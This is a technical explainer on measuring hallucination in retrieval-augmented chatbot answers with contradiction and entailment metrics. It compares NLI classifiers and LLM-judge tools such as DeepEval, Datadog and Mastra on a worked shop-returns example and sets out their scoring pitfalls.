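Contradiction alone does surprisingly well, given that the benchmark counts much unsupported content as inconsistent. In XSumFaith, for example, Maynez and colleagues labeled intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations separately, but the benchmark merges them into one "inconsistent" label. A pure contradiction metric should miss many of the extrinsic ones.

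The likely explanation is that the trained layer uses the whole distribution of contradiction probabilities, though this is an inference. An unsupported sentence may get moderate contradiction probabilities from several related source sentences, and the layer can learn that this pattern often means "inconsistent". The classifier may also label some invented details as contradictions because it treats both texts as describing the same event. Either way, unsupported content would worsen the score, so the trained version is not strictly a contradiction metric. Its 72.5% is not evidence that a plain maximum of contradiction probabilities would do as well.

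Contradiction alone and entailment alone have the same reported figures for two of the three classifiers, and adding the neutral label to contradiction changed none of its three figures. Such exact ties are unusual, which is another reason for caution, and it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on them.

A simpler way to use both labels is to subtract the contradiction probability from the entailment probability. For the shop, with invented entailment values, this gives:

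| Sentence | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Free return shipping | 0.01 | 0.95 | -0.94 |
| Refund within three working days | 0.05 | 0.10 | -0.05 |
| Text message | 0.02 | 0.08 | -0.06 |

Entailment alone gives the last three sentences almost the same score. Subtracting the contradiction score from the entailment score puts the contradicted sentence near -1 and the unsupported ones near 0.

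In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, using the whole source as one premise and the whole output as one hypothesis. They measured AUC, the chance that a metric ranks a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one. Subtracting contradiction raised AUC by 1.9 points on average. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, where AUC rose by 9.1 and 6.5 points. On the five summarisation datasets, the change was between -0.8 and +1.2 points.

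The reason is that about 2,700 faithful texts had entailment scores near zero. Human annotators can label a text faithful even though its source does not entail all of it. Steen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that replies "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". The source supports the comparison but not the bot's love of pancakes, and annotators ignore such small talk. The classifier labeled almost all of the 2,700 texts neutral, while nearly all the texts it labeled contradictory were unfaithful. The difference between the entailment and contradiction scores could therefore separate harmless unsupported remarks from real conflicts. This is good evidence for flagging a text with a high contradiction score, but it doesn't show that a text with a low one is faithful.

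Glover and colleagues got the opposite result on the SummaC benchmark. Subtracting contradiction lowered balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 69.0% with sentence pairs, but only from 76.4% to 75.8% with the full document as the premise. False alarms could explain the difference. The benchmark's documents average about 22 sentences, so taking the maximum over sentences allows about 22 chances for a false contradiction, while a single premise allows only one. Steen and colleagues also used a single premise, which may partly explain why subtraction helped them.

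*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) trains a classifier on the maximum and mean of each NLI probability, along with features such as word overlap, and the classifier learns how much weight to give them. On summaries, removing the contradiction scores lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.1 points, while removing the entailment scores lowered it by 4.5. Goswami and Kurra suggest that their test data may contain more unsupported statements than direct contradictions.

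### Check the formula behind the name

Two programs called "SummaC" may not compute the same score. Laban and colleagues describe the zero-shot version as using entailment alone, but Glover and colleagues noticed that the published code subtracts contradiction by default. A copy of the code in RL4LMs, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, does the same. For each sentence, it subtracts the highest contradiction score from the highest entailment score, then averages the results.

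The copy's other settings can also change a result, because it discards sentences of ten characters or fewer and reads only the first 100 pieces of a document. If the whole answer is "Lyon.", no sentence is left to check, so the program fills the matrix with zeros. If the user has switched the score to contradiction alone, the answer then gets 1 minus 0, a perfect score, whatever the source says.

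*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a detector whose formula is stricter than its description. A language model extracts the claims from an answer, and a classifier compares each one with the source at five levels of detail, from the whole text down to sixteen pieces. Each claim's score is its highest entailment score minus its highest contradiction score. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer. Otherwise, the answer's score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores.

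Oukelmoun and colleagues say that one confidently contradicted claim is enough to flag an answer. But the text message, at -0.06, would also be enough, although nothing contradicts it. Even a claim scoring +0.01 would be enough to flag an answer whose other three claims score 0.95, because the final result would be 0.70, above the 0.5 cut-off. HallDetect therefore behaves more like a strict support metric than a contradiction metric.

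On a set of news summaries, the method by Oukelmoun and colleagues found 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which language model extracted the claims. Its precision was 58% to 64%, so roughly four in ten of the summaries it flagged were faithful. They designed it for audits, where missing an error is worse than checking a good answer. They also report that splitting can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which creates false contradictions.

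### Contradictions across several passages

A pair matrix can miss a contradiction even if the classifier labels every pair correctly. Suppose the shop had two more documents, one saying the shop sends refunds only after inspecting the shoes and the other saying inspection takes at least five working days. Together they rule out the bot's promise of a refund within three working days. Neither document does so alone, so the correct label for each pair is neutral and the maximum stays low.

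Summaries often combine facts in this way. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) used word overlap to estimate how many source sentences each summary sentence draws on. In the four datasets they describe, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences were too far apart to fit in a five-sentence window, so splitting the source into paragraphs would often separate them.

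The InFusE method builds a separate premise for each summary sentence. It ranks the source sentences by entailment and adds them one at a time while the neutral probability keeps falling. As the neutral probability falls, the combined probability of entailment and contradiction rises. But the final score uses only entailment. The ranking does too, so it could leave out a source sentence that matters only for a contradiction.

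Schuster and colleagues join the passages with the highest entailment scores to those with the highest contradiction scores, and the classifier reads them together. On contracts with an average of 80 sentences, using the top five passages of each kind raised the F1 score for contradictions from 0.257 to 0.404.

Reading passages together can also remove false alarms. If a page about returning boots within 14 days seems to contradict the bot's claim about shoes, the classifier can now read that page alongside the document that allows 30 days for shoes. But the program still chooses passages by their individual scores, so it might leave both the inspection rule and the inspection time out of the second reading because each looks neutral on its own.

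Newer checkers that accept longer inputs can avoid some of this selection. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) describes SCALE, which uses the language model Flan-T5 as its classifier and can take source chunks as long as memory allows. Larger chunks make it more likely that related facts appear together, and they reduce the number of pairs that could produce a false contradiction. HALT-RAG instead uses separate windows of 320 tokens (words or parts of words), so it cannot detect a conflict that depends on text from two windows.

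A longer input limit does not guarantee accurate scores on long texts, as the poor full-text results of the MNLI classifiers show. The program may also cut off any text that exceeds the limit, so a contradiction in that text has no effect on the score. When Schuster and colleagues checked short claims against long premises, their classifier did well on premises longer than those in its training data, but its results dropped sharply near the input limit.

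Long answers are difficult even for a checker that reads the whole source. Schuster and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on the length of the hypothesis, probably because a longer text contains more claims. If the shop's answer is checked as one hypothesis, a single label has to cover a supported claim, a contradicted one and two unsupported ones. Splitting the answer avoids this, but someone then has to choose again between the mean and the maximum of the scores.

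## Asking a language model to find the contradictions

An LLM judge does the same job as an NLI classifier, but a developer can define in plain words what counts as a contradiction. The instructions can cover vague claims, guesses and summaries, and require the judge to quote the sentence an answer conflicts with. An LLM can also read the shop's three documents and the bot's four sentences together, so the program doesn't have to combine twelve pair scores. The program still has to turn the judge's findings into a result, and common tools do this so differently that the shop's answer passes with some and fails with others.

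Most of these tools don't ask the judge for an overall score. In a guide to LLM judges, Ip describes DeepEval's built-in metrics as a series of closed-ended checks and says that a program counts the results. Biswas and Vernier found LLMs better at guided summarising than at complex reasoning, so they designed Datadog's detector to have the judge fill in a form and ordinary code determine the verdict.

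### One verdict per document

DeepEval's hallucination metric works through the source documents one by one:

1. The tester supplies an answer and a list of documents to treat as true.
2. The judge decides, for each document, whether the answer contradicts it.
3. A program turns the verdicts into a fraction of all the documents.
4. It compares the fraction with a threshold to pass or fail the answer.

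There are two versions of the fraction. An older manual from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, gives this one:

> old score = contradicted documents / all documents

A low score was good, and an answer passed if it scored no more than the threshold, which was 0.5 by default. DeepEval's current manual turns the score around:

> new score = aligned documents / all documents

A document is aligned if the answer doesn't contradict it. A higher score is now better, and an answer passes if it scores at least the threshold, which is still 0.5. The bot's claim of free return shipping contradicts one of the shop's three documents, so the old score is 0.33 and the new one is 0.67, and the answer passes under both.

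An example in DeepEvalEx's *Hallucination Metric*, the manual for a version of DeepEval in the programming language Elixir, shows how lenient the default is. The answer is "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1969." One document gives the year as 1921, and the other describes the discovery that earned him the prize. The answer contradicts one of the two documents, so it scores 0.5 by the old formula and passes, even though its only sentence is wrong.

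DeepEval probably reversed the score in August 2026. Its changelog for that year, *2026* (2026), lists version 4.2.0 as a breaking change, which can stop existing code from working as before. The August summary mentions that key metrics now follow standard scoring conventions. With version 4.2.1, the developers added a documentation banner telling users that higher scores are now better on some metrics. Neither note names the hallucination metric, but its old and new manuals show the same reversal.

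The new score is 1 minus the old one, so with a threshold of 0.5 the same answers pass. With any other threshold, the upgrade changes the results. Suppose the shop had set a maximum of 0.2. The bot's answer used to fail, because its score of 0.33 was above 0.2. If nobody edits the setting, 0.2 becomes a minimum, and the answer passes with 0.67. The equivalent new threshold is 0.8. A shop that had set the maximum to 0, to allow no contradictions, would now pass every answer, including one that contradicts every document.

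Scoring an answer that directly contradicts its only document shows which version a program uses, because the old formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0. This is worth checking because the manual for Confident AI's online platform, which also runs DeepEval's metrics, still gives the old formula.

### Irrelevant documents dilute the score

The denominator is the number of documents, so the score depends on how many documents the tester supplies, even if the answer and its error stay the same. Suppose the shop adds seven documents on topics the bot's answer doesn't mention, such as gift cards and store locations. The old score falls from 0.33 to 0.10 and the new one rises from 0.67 to 0.90, so the answer appears to have improved on both.

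| Number of documents, one of them contradicted | Old score | New score | Result at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | fail |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | pass |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | pass |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | pass |

If an answer contradicts one of n documents, the new score is 1 - 1/n. At the default threshold, the answer therefore fails only if that document is the only one. Even at a threshold of 0.9, it passes if there are ten or more documents.

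The score depends as much on how the tester divides the text as on how much text there is. If the shop keeps its three facts on a single page, the answer contradicts the only document and scores 0, but the same answer scores 0.67 if the facts are on three separate pages. Copies of a contradicted page also lower the score. With three copies of the shipping page among five documents, the answer scores 0.40 and fails. But an answer could make five false statements about return shipping and still contradict only one document.

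A file-handling bug could therefore have affected the score. Version 4.1.10 of DeepEval, also from August 2026, fixed a bug in loading lists of source documents from CSV files, which could be saved with one separator and read with another. The changelog calls this silent data corruption. If a program reads three documents as one string, the denominator drops from 3 to 1. Printing the number of documents next to each score would reveal the error.

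These calculations assume that the judge treats an irrelevant document as aligned, which follows from DeepEval's description of the task as looking for contradictions. But DeepEvalEx allows only two verdicts, "yes" for a document the answer agrees with and "no" for one it contradicts, and the shop's opening hours fit neither. A judge that takes "agrees" literally could answer "no". The shop's answer would then score 0.33 by the new formula instead of 0.67, and seven more irrelevant documents would lower the score to 0.10 instead of raising it to 0.90. A tester can check how the judge treats irrelevant documents by scoring a correct answer against a single one.

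DeepEval's strict mode prevents dilution by giving an answer a perfect score only if it aligns with every document, and the worst score otherwise. The disadvantage is that each extra document adds another chance of a false alarm, as also happens when taking the maximum over many passages.

Judging each document separately can also miss a contradiction that appears only when two documents are combined. An example is the conflict between the promised three-day refund and the two documents about inspecting returned shoes. The judge may detect the conflict if it reads both documents, but the scoring has no obvious place to record it.

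### One verdict per claim

DeepEval has another metric for RAG systems, which counts claims in the answer. The procedure in DeepEval's *Faithfulness* has four steps:

1. The judge extracts factual statements, called truths, from the retrieved passages.
2. It extracts the claims from the answer.
3. It compares each claim with the truths and marks it "yes", "no" or "idk" (short for "I don't know").
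4. A program calculates the score from these verdicts.

A reader would expect only "yes" to earn credit, since the metric's name is faithfulness. But DeepEval's manual counts a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict the retrieved facts, so by default an "idk" is as good as a "yes":

> default score = (all claims - "no" claims) / all claims

For the shop's answer, the correct verdicts are "yes" for the 30-day limit, "no" for free shipping, and "idk" for both the three-day refund and the text message. The default score is 3/4, or 0.75, which passes both the default threshold of 0.5 and the 0.7 threshold in the manual's sample code.

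A setting called penalize_ambiguous_claims makes "idk" count as an error:

> stricter score = (all claims - "no" claims - "idk" claims) / all claims

The shop's answer now scores 0.25 and fails. This setting turns a contradiction metric into a support metric, though the setting's name doesn't make that clear. The documents don't mention a text message, but the promise of one isn't ambiguous.

The manual's FAQ confuses the two versions. It states that a true claim counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text doesn't contain it, which is correct only with the stricter setting. With the default, such a claim doesn't lower the score. In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, the developer eyanpen reports an answer that scored a perfect 1.00 after the judge had marked all 20 of its claims "idk".

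Many borderline cases depend on the rules in the judge's prompt. According to eyanpen, the judge may answer "no" only if the context directly contradicts the claim, must answer "idk" if the context doesn't support the claim, and must not rely on its own knowledge. A classifier trained on ANLI might decide that the shop's weekday opening hours contradict a claim that it is also open on Saturdays, but the word "directly" should push an LLM judge towards "idk". The same word could lead the judge to mark the three-day refund "idk" even when given both the inspection rule and the inspection time, because it has to combine them to find the conflict.

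The rule for "idk" can also be too strict. In one of eyanpen's tests, the source described in detail how the parts of a mobile phone network set up a data connection. The answer summarized this as close cooperation between several indispensable parts. The judge marked the claim "idk" because the source gave the details but didn't directly confirm the overall description. An "idk" doesn't lower the score by default, but with the stricter setting it lowers the score for an ordinary summary, which people often want from a RAG system.

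Developers can rewrite these rules because DeepEval accepts custom prompts. The manual recommends this especially for smaller judge models that follow instructions less well, and eyanpen suggests telling the judge to accept summaries that reasonably follow from the details. But custom prompts make scores from different teams harder to compare, because two teams can report the same "DeepEval faithfulness score" while using different definitions of a faithful claim.

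Leaving a fact out during extraction can change the score. DeepEval lets the user limit how many truths the judge extracts from the retrieved passages, and the judge then orders them by importance. With a limit of one, it might keep the 30-day return period and drop the shipping charge. No extracted truth would then contradict the claim of free shipping, so the correct verdict on it would be "idk" and the shop's answer would score 1.00. There is no limit by default, but the judge can still miss a fact.

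The score's denominator is the number of claims the judge extracts. From the sentence "You will get a text message when it is processed", one judge might extract a single claim, while another might also extract the claim that the shop will process the refund. The answer would then have five claims instead of four, and its default score would rise from 0.75 to 0.80. The manual's sample prompt for extracting claims could instead lower the count, because it pairs the sentence "CNN claims that the sun is 3 times smaller than earth" with an empty list of claims. A judge that learned from this example to skip reported statements would leave them out of the score.

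Unlike the hallucination metric, the faithfulness metric doesn't improve when someone adds irrelevant documents, provided the judge still finds the relevant fact. But it does improve when someone adds claims to the answer that conflict with nothing. Sixteen more of these would raise the shop's default score from 0.75 to 0.95, just as harmless sentences diluted the mean of the classifier's scores.

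### A list of disagreements

Datadog's detector avoids fractions. As Biswas and Vernier describe it, the judge searches for every point on which the answer and the context disagree, and concludes that the two agree only if the search finds nothing. For each disagreement, it fills in a form with:

- a quote from the context and a note of what type of quote it is
- a quote from the answer
- the type of disagreement, either a contradiction or an unsupported claim

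A correct list for the shop has three entries. Free return shipping is a contradiction, with "Return shipping costs $5" as the quote from the context. The three-day refund and the text message are unsupported claims.

Biswas and Vernier require quotes to keep the judge's reasoning close to the texts, and Datadog shows them to customers so they can find the error in a long answer. A simple program can also search both texts to check that the quoted words are there, which it couldn't do if the judge answered only "no."

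A judge looking for disagreements may list some that don't exist. For example, it might start an entry because the bot mentions the 30-day limit but not the full refund, even though leaving something out isn't a conflict. The form has one more type, "agreement", which lets the judge withdraw an entry after comparing the quotes. Without it, the judge would have to label the entry as one of two kinds of error.

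The form needs a fixed format so that a program can read it. Many systems enforce this with structured output. As the judge writes each token, a separate program works out which tokens the format allows next and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of zero. If the format allows only three disagreement types, the judge can't write a fourth. But changing the probabilities this way can make the judge's reasoning worse.

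Biswas and Vernier therefore split the work between two calls. In the first, the judge reasons and fills in the form freely, under instructions to criticise its own findings and consider other interpretations. In the second, a smaller and cheaper model copies the result into the required format. They developed this for models without built-in reasoning because reasoning models often cost more to train and do not always show their reasoning.

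In the prompt, they also renamed the context "expert advice" and the answer "candidate answer" so that the judge would treat the context as the authority. This matters when the context contains an error that the judge could detect from its training, because its task is to compare the two texts, not to correct the context.

Ordinary code then reads the form and flags the answer if at least one contradiction remains. Seven extra documents therefore make no difference unless they make the judge less accurate, and the correct sentences in a long answer don't offset an error. A yes-or-no result can't distinguish one minor slip from ten serious ones, though the list of contradictions can.

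Biswas and Vernier let customers choose which types of disagreement to flag. In Datadog's current manual, however, the detector always flags contradictions, and customers choose only whether it also flags unsupported claims, which Datadog recommends for sensitive uses. Either setting flags the shop's answer because of the shipping claim. Without that claim, only the setting that includes unsupported claims would flag it. Datadog offers the detector as a template that customers can edit, so here too the detector's name doesn't guarantee a particular prompt.

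### The same name for different counts

The developer framework Mastra shows how misleading a metric's description can be. Mastra's *Hallucination scorer* introduces its metric as one that identifies "direct contradictions between the context and the output". Further down, the scoring rules count unsupported claims as well:

> score = (contradicted claims + unsupported claims) / all claims

Lower scores are better. The shop's answer gets 0.75 because one of its four claims is contradicted and two are unsupported. Mastra's guide to interpreting scores describes 0.7 to 0.8 as "many contradictions", but this answer has only one.

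The manual for an older version of the metric, Mastra's *HallucinationMetric*, has the same written rules, but its examples don't follow them. In one, the source names Sam Altman, Greg Brockman "and others" as OpenAI's founders, describes Elon Musk as an early supporter, and gives an initial investment commitment of $1 billion. The answer names Musk and Altman as founders and gives the investment as $2 billion. The example score is 0.33, because the answer contradicts one of three statements in the source. The written rules should also count Musk's role as a founder as an error, since it is at best unsupported by the source, but the example does not. The example also divides by statements in the source instead of claims in the answer, so a longer source would lower the score for the same error, as in DeepEval's hallucination metric.

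Mastra counts a subjective statement, such as "Returns are easy", as a hallucination unless the source explicitly supports it. It accepts words such as "might" and "possibly" in claims about facts in the source, but not in claims about things the source leaves out, so "You might get a text message" still counts as an error. The source does include the charge for return shipping, so the rule appears to allow "Return shipping might be free", even though the source rules that out.

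Mastra's metric gives an empty answer a perfect score of 0, so if a fault makes the shop's bot return nothing, the bot's hallucination rate goes down. Datadog's detector doesn't run on empty answers, so they can't improve its results this way. Anyone who monitors a bot with Mastra's metric should count empty answers separately.

Arize's "hallucination" evaluator also looks for both contradicted and unsupported claims, but it checks a reply against the whole conversation, including earlier messages and the results of any tools the model used. Arize's faithfulness evaluator checks a single reply against retrieved text. DeepEval's hallucination and faithfulness metrics differ mainly in whether the tester or the search step supplied the source, and in whether they count documents or claims. Users therefore can't tell from the name alone what a metric counts.

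This table compares the methods on the shop's answer, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes:

| Method | What it counts | Divided by | Result with 3 documents | Result with 7 more irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident AI, old hallucination score | contradicted documents | all documents | 0.33, pass | 0.10, pass |
| DeepEval, new hallucination score | aligned documents | all documents | 0.67, pass | 0.90, pass |
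| DeepEval, faithfulness by default | claims without a contradiction | all claims | 0.75, pass | 0.75, pass |
| DeepEval, faithfulness with "idk" penalised | supported claims | all claims | 0.25, fail | 0.25, fail |
| Datadog | disagreements of the chosen types | nothing | flagged | flagged |
| Mastra, current scorer | contradicted and unsupported claims | all claims | 0.75 (low is good) | 0.75 (low is good) |

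DeepEval's default faithfulness score and Mastra's score are both 0.75, but DeepEval's means that one claim in four is contradicted, while Mastra's means that three in four are contradicted or unsupported.

### Using a decision model as the judge

DeepEval has also supported Jev since September 2026, when version 4.2.4 added it as an experimental feature. Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that answers set questions with probabilities instead of writing out a verdict. DeepEval's manuals now describe two ways to use it, but an ordinary LLM remains the default judge.

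In hybrid mode, Jev gives the verdicts and an LLM does the rest, such as extracting claims. For the hallucination metric, Jev answers one yes-or-no question per document, and the document counts as aligned if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. For the faithfulness metric, it answers one question per claim. The claim counts as truthful if the probability is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline otherwise.

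Unlike a one-word verdict, a probability shows which decisions were close. But a single probability of "yes" has to represent three possible relations between a claim and its source. If Jev gives the text message claim 0.5, the claim is borderline. The same score could also mean that Jev can't determine whether a claim conflicts with the source. If Jev instead treats missing support as a reason to answer "no" and gives 0.1, the metric records a contradiction where there is none. The two-way NLI score has a similar problem because it also drops the neutral option. Testing a few clearly unsupported claims would show how Jev scores them.

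Jev can also score an answer by itself. In this mode, it answers three questions about the entire answer instead of giving a verdict for each document or claim, and the score is a weighted average of the results. For both metrics, one question is whether the answer is free of contradictions (weight 1). For the hallucination metric, the other two are whether the answer agrees with every document (weight 2) and how much of it is consistent with the documents (weight 1). For the faithfulness metric, they are whether the source supports every claim (weight 2) and how much of the answer the source supports (weight 1).

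The change of mode can reverse the result. Suppose Jev answers the yes-or-no questions with complete confidence, always correctly, and answers the "how much" question with the correct share of claims. The shop's answer contradicts a document, so it gets 0 for the two yes-or-no questions in the hallucination metric. Three of its four claims conflict with nothing, which gives 0.75 for the remaining question:

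> score = (2 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.75) / 4 = 0.19

The next table also includes a version of the answer without the false sentence about shipping. This version has one supported claim and two unsupported ones.

| Metric and answer | LLM judge, default settings | Jev alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, full answer | 0.67, pass | 0.19, fail |
| Hallucination, without the shipping sentence | 1.00, pass | 1.00, pass |
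| Faithfulness, full answer | 0.75, pass | 0.06, fail |
| Faithfulness, without the shipping sentence | 1.00, pass | 0.33, fail |

Jev's mode largely removes dilution from the hallucination metric. An answer with a clear contradiction can score at most 0.25, however many documents the tester adds. In the faithfulness metric, the mode gives three quarters of the weight to support, so the answer in the last row fails even though it contradicts nothing. The faithfulness metric now mainly measures support instead of contradiction, but its name and threshold are unchanged.

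### Changing the judge or running it again

Two judges can produce very different hallucination rates even with the same prompt and formula. Biswas and Vernier gave two models the same prompt, written by the company Patronus AI, and tested them on RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled answers. Patronus AI's own small model, Lynx, flagged 86% of the hallucinated answers, and 64% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. GPT-4o flagged only 68% of the hallucinated answers, but 91% of its flags were correct.

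These figures also show how the judge affects the reported rate. The number of correct flags is recall times the number of hallucinated answers, and dividing it by precision gives the total number of flags:

> flagged answers / hallucinated answers = recall / precision

The ratio is about 1.35 for Lynx and 0.75 for GPT-4o. On the same answers, a team using Lynx would report 1.8 times the hallucination rate that a team using GPT-4o would. The prompt also affects the ratio, which rose to 1.06 for GPT-4o with Datadog's prompts. Both models are old by now, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. A drop in the hallucination rate after a change of judge is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has improved.

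A software upgrade can change the judge model without the team intending it. DeepEval's hallucination metric used GPT-4o by default in the older manual and uses GPT-5.4 in the current one, so a team that never named a model may have changed judges when it upgraded. Small edits to the prompt can also change verdicts. In version 4.1.10, DeepEval's developers reworded several prompts, including one for checking the faithfulness of answers with images, because some model providers' safety filters had blocked them. Borderline verdicts may shift slightly as a result, according to the changelog. To compare two versions of a bot, a tester should therefore keep the judge model, prompt and software version the same, or rescore both with the new setup.

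An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. How much this matters depends on how close the score is to the threshold. Suppose the judge always marks free shipping "no" but also marks each of the shop's two unsupported claims "no" in 20% of runs, independently. With DeepEval's default faithfulness score and a threshold of 0.7, the answer passes with 0.75 if both claims get "idk", and fails with 0.50 or less if either gets "no". It therefore fails in

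> 1 - 0.8^2 = 36%

of runs. With a threshold of 0.5, it fails only if both claims get "no", which happens in 4% of runs. In a short answer, a single verdict moves the score a long way, so the result can be unstable even if the judge is fairly consistent.

DeepEval's *Introduction to LLM Benchmarks* lists a command-line option that repeats each test a chosen number of times. Another option reuses stored results, but only if the tester hasn't asked for repeats. Repeats that reused a stored score would all match, which would be no evidence that the judge is stable.

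Repeating a test and taking the most common verdict on each claim reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as treating an irrelevant document as a contradiction. DeepEval also lets testers mark a metric as "flaky", which stops its failures from failing the whole test run. This is convenient if the judge's verdicts on a harmless summary vary between runs, but it hides a real error if the bot is wrong about the shipping charge and the judge detects it only half the time.

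## Answers the source neither supports nor contradicts

An answer can get a perfect score from a contradiction metric even if its source supports none of it. One example is the answer mentioned earlier that scored 1.00 with 20 "idk" verdicts. eyanpen was testing a GraphRAG system, which organises its documents as a graph of linked facts before searching them. The question was how the core of a 5G phone network sets up a data connection. The system answered in technical detail and listed the duties of each part of the network. But the search had found only tables of contents from the technical standards, which listed section titles such as "5.6 Session Management".

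A table of contents gives no information about how a connection works, so the judge could only answer "idk". The perfect score came with an explanation that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". With the setting that penalises "idk", the same 20 verdicts give a score of (20 - 0 - 20)/20 = 0.00.

The judge made no mistake here. eyanpen had switched to a stricter judge model, but that doesn't help, because a stricter judge changes doubtful "yes" verdicts to "idk" and the default formula treats the two alike. An NLI classifier that correctly predicts neutral for all 20 claims would give the same result, because a contradiction metric ignores unsupported claims by definition.

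### A poorer source can give a better score

The less a source contains, the fewer claims it can rule out. Suppose the search step drops one document and the answer stays the same. If the remaining documents rule out a claim, the full set ruled it out too. Dropping a document can therefore turn a contradicted claim into an unsupported one, but never the reverse. This table shows DeepEval's two faithfulness scores for the shop's answer, assuming correct verdicts:

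| Retrieved documents | "idk" verdicts | Default score | Score with "idk" penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, shipping, opening hours | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Returns, opening hours | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Opening hours | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When the search step misses the shipping page, no retrieved document contradicts the claim of free return shipping, so the default score rises to 1.00 even though the customer still gets the wrong price. The last row resembles the 5G case because the only document found is unrelated to the question.

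This can mislead a developer who has just improved the search step. If the new version finds the shipping page that the old one missed, the default score for the same answer falls from 1.00 to 0.75. The bot might also use the new page to correct its answer, so the score could move either way. The number of "idk" verdicts rises as the documents become less relevant, which makes it a useful warning sign.

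DeepEval's manual attributes a low faithfulness score to the model that writes the answer, and recommends two other metrics for checking retrieval. But the default score can be high even when retrieval fails completely. The manual also describes a "classic confidently-wrong case", in which a model relies on what it learned in training and gives a relevant answer with low faithfulness. The 5G answer was probably produced this way, but its faithfulness score was perfect. eyanpen recommends penalising "idk" and adding a separate metric that checks whether the source supports the answer.

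### Empty answers and refusals

An answer without claims can't contradict anything either. Mastra's metric gives an empty answer its best score. DeepEval's manual has no rule for an answer without claims, and its formula would divide zero by zero. A tester can find out what DeepEval does by scoring an empty answer.

Refusals matter more, because a refusal is sometimes the right answer. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) told models to reply "Unable to answer based on given passages" when the passages lacked the information. That would have been a good reply to the 5G question. But the best score a refusal can get is 1.00, which the 20 unsupported claims also got, so a contradiction metric gives a developer no reason to prefer the refusal. It also scores a bot that refuses every question higher than one that usually answers correctly but sometimes contradicts its source.

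A support metric does penalise the 20 claims, but it doesn't penalise a bot for leaving out useful information. Maynez and colleagues point out that a summariser could satisfy an entailment measure by copying the first sentence of the document.

One remedy is to measure how much supported information an answer contains. The LongWiki test in the HalluLens benchmark does this with a quota of supported claims. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* sets the quota at 32. In its example, an answer with ten supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1 but a recall of 10/32, so its F1 score is 0.476. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. A quota of 32 suits long encyclopedia-style answers, but a shop's support bot would need a much smaller one. Counting refusals separately is simpler, though someone still has to decide which were justified.

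### How many errors a contradiction metric can find

Suppose people have labelled a set of answers and counted unsupported claims as errors. (Whether they should do so is a separate decision.) Let u be the share of faulty answers whose only errors are unsupported claims. The other faulty answers each contain at least one contradicted claim. Let r_c be the metric's recall on answers with a contradicted claim, and r_u its recall on answers with only unsupported ones. Then:

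> overall recall = (1 - u) × r_c + u × r_u

For example, a set of 100 faulty answers might include 60 that contradict the source and 40 that have only unsupported claims. A metric that flags 54 of the 60 and none of the 40 has a recall of 0.9 on the contradictions (r_c), 0 on the unsupported claims (r_u), and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54 overall. Even if it flagged all 60 contradictions, its overall recall would be only 0.60.

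When r_u is zero, overall recall can't exceed 1 - u, even with a better judge or classifier. The formula also works for claims, sentences or characters, as long as every term uses the same unit.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) uses an ordinary hallucination rate, which is the share of answers with a neutral or contradicted claim, and a strict rate, which is the share with a contradicted claim. If both rates are measured on the same answers, dividing the strict rate by the ordinary one gives 1 - u, where u is the share of answers counted in the ordinary rate that have no contradicted claim. If the ordinary rate were 30% and the strict rate 12%, u would be 60%.

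### The share of unsupported errors in labelled data

The RAGTruth corpus contains nearly 18,000 answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news articles, and described businesses using structured data and customer reviews. Annotators marked each error as either a "conflict" or "baseless information". It is a conflict if the model writes that a restaurant takes reservations when the data list reservations as "false". If a review praises the happy hour and the model adds that it runs daily from 4 to 7 pm, the added detail is baseless information. Annotators found at least one error in 43% of the answers.

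*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* counts errors by type for three of the six models, with 1,959 answers from each. Llama 2 7B gave 1,207 answers with errors. Of these, 603 contained a conflict and the other 604 (50%) contained only baseless information. The share with only baseless information was 45% for Llama 2 13B and 46% for Mistral 7B. A perfect contradiction metric would therefore miss about half of these models' faulty answers.

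A contradiction metric alone would also show no improvement from the smaller Llama model to the larger one. The larger model made errors in 57% of its answers and the smaller one in 62%, but both had conflicts with the source in 31% (616 answers for the larger model and 603 for the smaller).

Even these figures overstate how well a contradiction metric catches baseless information, because an answer can contain both types of error. Llama 2 7B wrote 849 answers with baseless information, and 245 of them also contained a conflict. A contradiction metric would flag those 245 because of the conflict. If someone then corrected only the conflicts, the answers would pass with their baseless information still in place.

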